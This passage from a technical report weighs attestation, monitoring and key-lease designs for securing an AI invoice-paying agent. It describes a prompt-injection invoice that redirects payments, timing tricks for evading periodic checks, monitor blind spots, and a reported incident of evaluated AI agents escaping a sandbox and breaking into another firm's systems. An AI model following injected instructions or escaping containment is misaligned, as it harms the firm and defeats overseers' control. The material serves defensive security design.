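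The protocol does not quite fit key release, because the report that lists the agent's parts comes with the result, after the agent has run. The agent needs the credential before it can pay anything, so the broker has to decide whether to release it before that report exists. The broker could release the credential based on the platform's evidence and trust the platform to pass it only to the invoice agent. Omega could probably issue the list earlier, since it measures the agent's code, model and adapters before the first run.

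### What the tests of Omega covered

The researchers tested a prototype on a server with two AMD processors and one NVIDIA H100:

| Measurement | One confidential virtual machine per agent | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Time to start an agent | About 18 seconds | About 0.1 seconds |
| Peak memory with many idle agents | 10.55 times as much as Omega | 1.54 GiB more than ordinary containers |
| Time per step in web tasks | 5% to 20% longer than with Omega in most cases | 36% longer than containers on average |
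| Time until the model's first output | 31.8 milliseconds | 31.3 milliseconds |
| Longest 1% of scheduling delays, simulated | More than 38 seconds | About 20 times shorter |

The containers used a graphics processor without memory protection, which explains part of their lead. Even so, the 36% figure does not support the claim in the paper's introduction that Omega matches the performance of deployments without confidential computing.

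A more serious limitation is that the prototype lacked the privilege-level isolation on which the design depends. Bodea and colleagues also evaluated it without the trusted boot. They separately measured the time needed to switch between levels, about 0.01 milliseconds per round trip, and estimated that the switches would add at most 0.03% to the total time. That estimate is plausible, but they did not test whether the isolation would withstand an attack.

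Omega also checks tool calls against a policy. In five attack scenarios, malicious text succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts without the policy and in none with it, though one scenario relied on the user to refuse a request for confirmation. The researchers wrote the policies for these particular attacks. With the largest model tested, the agent made the correct tool call for 81% of prompts under attack, compared with 99% without an attack.

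The design assumes that the AMD and NVIDIA hardware and the cryptography are sound, and it requires trust in the monitor, platform and orchestrator. It does not cover physical attacks, side channels (leaks through timing and similar signals), denial of service, or the compromise of a part after it has passed its check.

### One machine per agent or many agents per machine

The two arrangements differ in what the broker can know about the recipient of a key:

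| Question | One virtual machine per agent | Many agents in one virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| What separates two agents? | The processor, with a different memory key for each machine | Page tables set by shared software |
| What could a flaw in the system beneath an agent expose? | That agent's secrets | Every agent's secrets |
| How does the broker know the agent's code? | The processor's digest covers it, through the dm-verity root hash | The processor identifies the monitor, and measured software identifies the agent |
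| How detailed is the description? | One digest for the whole image | Separate hashes for the agent, model, adapters and policy |
| How many agents fit on a server? | About 500 | More, within the limits of memory and the graphics processor |

Omega's description is more detailed, but more of it depends on software. With one machine per agent, the broker releases the credential to exactly one image, but a changed digest alone does not show whether the developer corrected a spelling mistake in the prompt or added a tool. Omega can show which part changed if its platform is working correctly.

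Separate virtual machines do not fully isolate agents either. In Bodea and colleagues' comparison, agents in separate machines still shared one model service. Forough and colleagues cite the LeftoverLocals vulnerability, in which data left in a graphics processor's memory let one customer reconstruct another's conversation. The firm would need a separate model service for each agent, or at least one that clears its memory between agents.

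The survey by Forough and colleagues compares seven systems against nine security goals. Only Omega covers all nine at least partially. The survey rates Omega's coverage as full for the confidentiality of inputs and models and for the integrity of execution, tool calls and messages. It rates the coverage as partial for stored memory, provenance, freshness and side channels.

The marks are based on the mechanisms a paper describes, so Omega gets full marks for execution integrity even though its prototype lacked the hardware isolation. Its partial mark for side channels also seems generous, since Bodea and colleagues exclude such attacks. Forough and colleagues conclude that no widely established framework yet protects a production agent end to end.

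The invoice agent should have a virtual machine of its own. It runs for weeks, so 18 seconds at start-up hardly matter, and the credential is valuable enough to keep away from other agents. Omega's design is better suited to a provider that starts thousands of short-lived agents that hold little worth stealing.

### Agent manifests

A manifest is a signed list of an agent's parts, with a hash or name for each. For an agent in its own virtual machine, it could provide the detail that a single digest lacks.

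*Agent Manifest SDK* documents an early version of one such format. Its ten entries include the system prompt, policy, tool descriptions, model, document collection and approved memory. The other four cover the supply chain, delegation from other agents, human approvals and a record of decisions. The format identifies a locally run model by its hash, but a model reached through a provider's service only by its version name. The example in the documentation fills in three of the ten entries.

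OPAQUE (2026), the security company that released the format, claims in a press release that an altered agent can no longer pass for an approved one, but it gives no test results. The claim can be true only for parts that the manifest identifies by hash, and only if measured software calculates those hashes from the parts in use. The software can also fall back on a mode with no hardware evidence, which would not convince a broker that distrusts the host.

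*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a monitor that checks three things before each agent runs: the model's identity, the names of the tools' code modules and functions, and a hash of the system prompt. The paper only simulates this, with the monitor running in the same process as the agent and no signed reports or measurement of the host. The simulation can test the logic of the checks, but on a rented machine an administrator could edit the monitor.

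*TRACE v0.1*, a related format for recording what an agent did, has separate fields for the model's weights, the virtual machine's measurement, the policy and the tool calls. Its sample record describes a payment agent that uses one of Anthropic's Claude models and includes a digest of the weights. Anthropic does not publish those weights, so a customer would have to get the digest from Anthropic and could not check it independently.

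The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, has taken over governance of TRACE. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the TRACE software library in ten weeks, but downloads do not measure how many agents use it.

The firm could use a manifest without any of these products. The measured runtime would load the prompt, weights, tool list and guardrail settings, hash each one to build the manifest, and put the manifest's hash into the attestation report with the nonce and the runtime's public key. The broker would compare each entry in the manifest with the firm's approved values before releasing the credential. If the runtime later accepted a new tool or prompt, it would have to discard the credential and request it again with a new manifest.

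## What proof at boot says about a running agent

The key broker checks the invoice agent's evidence once, when the virtual machine starts, but the agent may then hold the payment credential for weeks. Security engineers call the interval between a check and the use that relies on it a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Spina and colleagues write that most current practice verifies a machine only once, usually at boot. Such a check would miss a machine that later loads unauthorised code or starts sending data out.

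New hardware evidence does not close this gap, because a report signed three weeks after launch still contains the original launch digest. The report lists current firmware versions, so it can reveal a change in the platform, but it cannot reveal a change in the guest's software.

### An exploited kernel, a new package and a persuasive invoice

Suppose an attacker emails the firm a PDF invoice that takes over the program reading it. The attacker's code then uses a flaw in the kernel to gain control of the guest's operating system, and can read the payment credential from memory.

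Repeated measurement can detect a compromise after boot if the attacker changes something it measures. An attacker who wants to keep control often edits the system call table, a list of addresses the kernel uses to handle programs' requests, such as opening a file or sending data. Replacing one address makes the attacker's code run on every request of that kind. A program that hashed the table every minute and compared the result with the hash from boot would detect the change. But an attacker who only wants to steal the credential can read it and send it out without changing the table.

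The measuring program also needs accurate data. If it gets that data from the kernel it measures, an exploited kernel can supply a clean copy of the table. On SEV-SNP, the program could run at VMPL0, where it can read the kernel's memory directly and the kernel cannot alter the program.

A new package is easier to detect. Suppose the agent installs a library to read an unfamiliar invoice format. The measured disk is read-only, so the library goes on the writable disk and the launch digest stays the same. When the library loads, Linux's IMA adds its hash to the log, and the verifier finds that the library isn't approved. Any unapproved library fails this check, whether it is useful or malicious, so the firm should forbid installation on the running machine and put new libraries in a new image.

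In the third case, a supplier's invoice contains a line addressed to the language model, with a false notice that the supplier has changed banks and an instruction to use a new account number. The model follows the instruction, and the agent pays a thief. This is called prompt injection, an attack in which the model follows instructions in text that it received as data.

Every measured byte stayed the same. The control loop called the model and carried out its answer, as its code specifies, and the payment went to the usual payment service through the usual connector. The agent's behavior depends on its code, its weights and the text it reads, and only the text was different. The firm could also hash the invoice, but every honest invoice has a new hash too, so there would be nothing to compare it with.

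Spina and colleagues place prompt injection outside the scope of infrastructure attestation. They also list attacks that change only data among the remaining risks. In their example, an attacker changes the value in memory that marks a user as an administrator, which triggers none of the signals their monitoring collects.

A rule in the measured control loop can stop the model's mistake from causing the false payment. The loop would compare each account number with the firm's own supplier records and refuse any payment that doesn't match.

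### Which way the protection faces

In a confidential virtual machine, the processor stops the hypervisor from reading the agent's memory, but it does not limit what the agent can send to the payment service, the mailbox or an unknown server.

A confidential virtual machine makes outside supervision harder, because the cloud operator cannot inspect its memory if it behaves suspiciously. The operator can still watch the volume and destination of network traffic, cut the connection or stop the machine. A sandbox contains an agent by limiting which files, programs and networks it can reach. The firm may need both a confidential virtual machine and a sandbox, and evidence that one is in place does not show that the other is.

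In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OPAQUE (2026), which sells confidential-computing software, used the incident to argue for attested evidence. It claims that written policies and sandbox configurations do not by themselves prove which controls stayed in force or what a system did.

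The claim is correct but incomplete. Attested evidence could have shown which image the agents started from and which policy the machine had loaded. If a recorder outside the agents' reach had logged their tool calls, investigators would also have had a list that the agents could not edit, which is valuable when the software under investigation may have had access to ordinary logs.

Attestation probably would not have prevented the incident. By OPAQUE's own account, the testers had deliberately reduced some safeguards, and the models found an unexpected path out. The evidence would have accurately shown the reduced safeguards, and the testers would have approved them. A sandbox configuration with an unnoticed hole also has a valid hash. Hugging Face could require evidence from clients that log in normally, but an intruder who exploits a flaw can bypass the login. The incident supports the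 case for better records, but stopping the agents would have required a stronger sandbox.

### Continuous attestation in MITRE's draft

The framework by Spina and colleagues at MITRE tries to close the gap after boot by repeating the check for as long as the machine runs. It divides the evidence into three layers:

| Layer | Question for the invoice agent | Evidence | When the machine collects it |
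|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Is this genuine hardware with acceptable firmware? | Attestation report, boot measurements | Mainly at boot |
| Image | Did the approved software load? | Image hashes, signatures, IMA log | At boot, and when containers start or change |
| Run-time | Has anything changed, or started to behave oddly? | Kernel tables and modules, new programs, network connections | Every 60 seconds by default |

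The run-time layer has two parts. The first checks the kernel by hashing the system call and interrupt tables and comparing the loaded kernel modules with a list. The second watches applications through eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. This part compares new processes, outgoing connections and patterns of system calls with what the firm expects.

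A program inside the confidential virtual machine collects this evidence, and an "appraiser" inside or next to it does the comparison and sends out only a signed verdict. Spina and colleagues give two practical reasons for this design: the raw evidence stays private, and a kernel check may involve gigabytes of memory. However, the firm then depends on an appraiser that may share a machine with the attacker. Running the appraiser at VMPL0, which the framework allows, reduces that risk.

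The platform and image layers can only pass or fail. The run-time layer can also give an alert, which lets the firm log unusual behaviour while it is still learning what is normal. Fixed rules combine the results:

- If any active layer fails, the machine fails, and it loses its access to keys at once.
- If no layer fails but one gives an alert, the machine keeps its access and the firm receives the alert.
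- If every active layer passes, nothing changes.
- If the machine stops reporting for two intervals, it fails. With the default interval, that takes 120 seconds.
- If the machine restarts, it inherits no trust and has to pass the whole procedure again.

The word "active" matters because only one of the framework's three profiles, "Full", includes the run-time layer. A product could follow the "Hardware" profile and prove only that the machine is a genuine trusted execution environment. The firm should therefore ask any vendor which layers its product checks, which the framework requires vendors to disclose.

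Spina and colleagues are frank about what the run-time layer can miss:

- Linux has legitimate ways to attach extra code to kernel functions, for example for debugging. An attacker who uses them leaves the hashed tables unchanged. Detecting this requires a list of all active attachments, which not every product will produce.
- An attacker who stays within the expected pattern of behaviour triggers nothing.
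- The monitoring does not look inside permitted connections. Data can leave in the names that a program looks up on the internet, or within ordinary requests to a permitted service.
- Monitoring of graphics processors depends on what their makers expose, and there is no standard for it yet.

The false payment falls into two of these gaps because the agent behaves as usual and sends the wrong account number inside an encrypted request to a permitted service.

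### How much can happen between two checks

A repeated check detects a change after it has happened, while prevention stops the change or makes it useless. For example, when dm-verity finds an altered disk block, the read fails and the altered code never runs.

If the agent is checked every 60 seconds, an attacker who breaks in at a random moment has an average of 30 seconds before the next check, and at most 60. If the agent can submit one payment per second, the attacker can make 30 payments on average and 60 in the worst case. Copying the credential to another machine takes a few milliseconds, so no realistic interval between checks would prevent it.

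An attacker who undoes their changes before the next check may escape notice. Suppose the attacker alters the system call table for 6 seconds and then restores it. If checks run once a minute and the attacker can't predict when, the chance that one falls within those 6 seconds is 10%. If they run every 10 seconds, the chance is 60%. If the attacker knows the schedule and starts right after a check, the chance is zero in both cases.

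Logs detect short-lived programs more reliably than snapshots. The hash of a table describes only the moment of measurement, whereas IMA adds an entry for each new program, and the extend rule prevents later software from removing that entry from the register. A program that ran for 6 seconds therefore still appears at the next check, if the kernel was sound when the program loaded. Spina and colleagues also recommend checks on demand, which the firm could run before a large payment or after news of a kernel flaw.

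A planned restart is a simpler option. It clears changes that exist only in memory, and the processor measures the guest again. With the 18-second boot that Bodea and colleagues measured, the invoice agent could restart every night without much inconvenience. The restart does not clean the writable disk or repair the flaw, so an attacker who still has the malicious PDF can send it again.

### What the firm can take back

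When a check fails, the firm wants to withdraw the secrets the broker has released. Spina and colleagues recommend releasing keys only after attestation and revoking them when any layer fails, so that the workload "effectively becomes inert". Revocation works for only some secrets.

The payment credential works only while the payment service accepts it. The firm can ask the service to cancel it, and once the service does, nobody who has a copy can pay with it. Payments already made need a separate recovery process.

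Once the guest has the disk key in memory, it can decrypt the disk without contacting the broker. If the broker then deletes its copy or marks the key as revoked, that only prevents later releases. Stopping the virtual machine removes the key from that machine's memory, but an attacker may already have sent it to someone with a copy of the encrypted disk. Re-encrypting the disk with a new key protects future records but not the old copy, and the same is true of model weights.

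The firm can limit this loss by encrypting each month's invoices with a separate key, which the agent requests only when it needs that month. A revocation then protects every month the agent has not opened. This makes the agent depend on the broker throughout its work, not only at start-up.

Revocation should also not depend on the host, because a hostile cloud operator could ignore a request to stop the machine. The payment service, the broker and the firm's other services have to enforce the revocation.

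### Short leases

A lease is a credential that expires after a set time unless renewed. The broker renews the invoice agent's lease only while the agent's machine passes its checks, so a machine that fails them loses access when its lease expires, even if no revocation message arrives.

The framework's default interval between checks is 60 seconds, and its longest recommended lifetime for an identity document is three intervals, or 180 seconds. If an attacker breaks in just after one check, the machine can still renew its document just before the next check fails 60 seconds later. Unless someone can cancel the document early, it remains valid for another 180 seconds, which gives the attacker up to 4 minutes in total. If the attacker instead stops the machine from answering checks, the failure comes after 120 seconds, and the total rises to as much as 5 minutes.

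The length of the lease determines how much can be lost and how long an outage the agent can tolerate. The next table covers a case in which the payment service limits the agent to 1,000 euros per minute and cannot cancel a credential before it expires. In this case, a check detects the attack within a minute, and the agent renews each lease halfway through.

| Lease | Longest use by a thief | Largest loss | Broker outage that the agent is certain to survive |
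|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 4 minutes | 4,000 euros | 1.5 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 16 minutes | 16,000 euros | 7.5 minutes |
| 24 hours | 24 hours and 1 minute | 1,441,000 euros | 12 hours |

If the payment service can cancel a credential immediately and a check detects the theft, the largest loss falls to about 1,000 euros in every row. Short leases still help because they also limit thefts that no check detects. If an attacker copies the credential without leaving a trace, the agent keeps passing its checks, but the copy stops working when its lease ends, as long as each renewal issues a new credential instead of extending the old one.

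The invoice agent can avoid much of this trade-off by requesting the credential only when it has payments to make. If it pays once a day in a batch that takes 10 minutes, one 15-minute lease is enough. A valid credential then exists for about 1% of the day, and a broker outage at any other time does not affect payments. This requires a payment service that issues short-lived credentials, or a proxy that holds the permanent one.

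Leases do not protect against the malicious invoice, because the machine passes every check and the broker renews the lease. Spending limits and the comparison with supplier records still apply.

### TRACE: a signed record of an agent's work

Two recent projects try to attest what an agent does as well as what code it runs. TRACE defines a signed record that an agent's operator can give to customers or auditors. OPAQUE introduced TRACE in June 2026 and contributed it to the Linux Foundation in August.

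*TRACE v0.1* includes a sample record for a payment agent. The record contains the launch measurement, a hash of the policy, a statement that the policy was enforced and not merely loaded, and the verifier's verdict. A transparency log holds an entry for each record, so the operator cannot replace one later without detection.

For the agent's actions, the sample contains only the number of tool calls, three, and a hash of the transcript. Leaving out the transcript protects confidential data in a record meant for sharing, but it also means an auditor cannot learn from the record who received money. For that, the auditor needs the transcript itself, which they can hash to confirm that nobody has changed it. The hash is of no use if the operator has lost the transcript.

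In the Internet draft *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) take the other approach by defining a signed format for the contents themselves, including messages, tool calls and the model's reasoning. They call it essential to show that recorded behaviour truthfully represents actual behaviour. A signature alone cannot show this, because it proves only that the record has not changed since someone signed it.

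Khare, who developed a tool for recording agents' sessions, explains that a proxy between an agent and its tools can record only the requests that pass through it, so an intact record can still be incomplete. If the invoice agent's code contacted the payment service directly, a recorder in the proxy would miss the payment and still produce a valid record.

TRACE's reference software enforces policy at the point where the agent calls its tools, so it has this limit unless the machine blocks every other route. Anyone who relies on the record must also trust the recorder and the kernel beneath it. The launch measurement gives grounds for trusting both at the start. After a kernel exploit, an attacker might be able to feed the recorder false events or use its signing key, and the record would still contain the same launch measurement.

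*TRACE v0.1* describes itself as a developer preview that may change incompatibly before version 1.0. It is also unclear where its technical development will take place. The Linux Foundation (2026) named the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, as host, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the foundation's and OPAQUE's statements later no longer mentioned the coalition.

### AEGIS: checking an agent's behaviour every second

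AEGIS works while the agent is running and can stop it. Li, Niu and colleagues designed AEGIS for research computing clusters, where many users share machines and storage (*Attestation is All You Need*, 2026). The threat they address is the "hijacked authorized agent", which has valid credentials but follows an attacker's instructions. Identity and permission checks do not stop such an agent, because everything it does is within its user's rights.

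Each agent has a profile of permitted behaviour covering files, network addresses, tools, running time and the flow of data between agents. Monitoring programs on each machine watch six system calls, including those that open files, make connections and start programs. Every second, a collector signs a bundle of evidence and sends it to a central verifier. Depending on the severity of a violation, the system slows the agent down, cuts its access to shared storage, suspends it, or ends the job and revokes its credentials.

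Li and colleagues tested four kinds of attack on a server with an AMD processor:

- instructions hidden in shared files
- instructions left in a temporary folder by another user's job
- a compromised tool
- two agents that pass data to each other

AEGIS detected each kind of attack in all three trials, after a median of about half a second. That delay mostly reflects the set-up, since the researchers started each attack halfway through a one-second interval. With a 10-second interval, detection took 5 seconds.

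The attacks sent out a median of 50 to 519 bytes before detection, depending on the type of attack. That is a trivial amount of scientific data, but a payment credential can fit in it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS confines an attack but does not prevent its first step.

The tests are also small. In a separate controlled study, AEGIS found three of the four attacks with its optional list of known attack patterns turned off, which is the default. It raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions. Even if those actions were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%, which would be far too high for an agent that performs thousands of actions a day. The verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time, but in a test that only read files, reading took 28% longer.

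AEGIS assumes that the kernel, the collector on each machine and the scheduler that assigns jobs can be trusted. This is reasonable for a university that runs its own cluster. On a rented machine, the host administrator controls all three and could sign a clean bundle for a hijacked agent, so the firm would have to put the collector in the invoice agent's measured image and run the verifier itself. Proof at boot would then show that the right collector had started, and the collector would monitor the agent until an attacker took over the kernel it depends on.

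| | TRACE | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of actions | Number of tool calls and a hash of the transcript | File access, connections, programs started, amounts of data |
| Response to a violation | None from the record; separate software can enforce the policy | Slows, isolates, suspends or ends the agent |
| What has to be sound | The recorder and the kernel beneath it | The kernel, collector, scheduler and verifier |
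| After a payment to the wrong account | A valid record, and possibly a transcript containing the account number | No violation, if the profile permits the payment service |

The last row follows from where each system monitors the agent. AEGIS monitors traffic after encryption, so it can detect the connection to the payment service and measure how many bytes the agent sent, but it can't read the account number. TRACE's software inspects the tool call before encryption, so it could enforce a rule about account numbers if somebody had written one.

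Each day the firm can also compare the payment service's own statement, which no software in the guest can alter, with the agent's transcript and the firm's supplier records. If a payment on the statement is missing from the transcript, either the recorder failed or someone else used the credential. If a payment appears in both the statement and the transcript but went to an account that is not in the supplier records, this suggests that an invoice deceived the agent.
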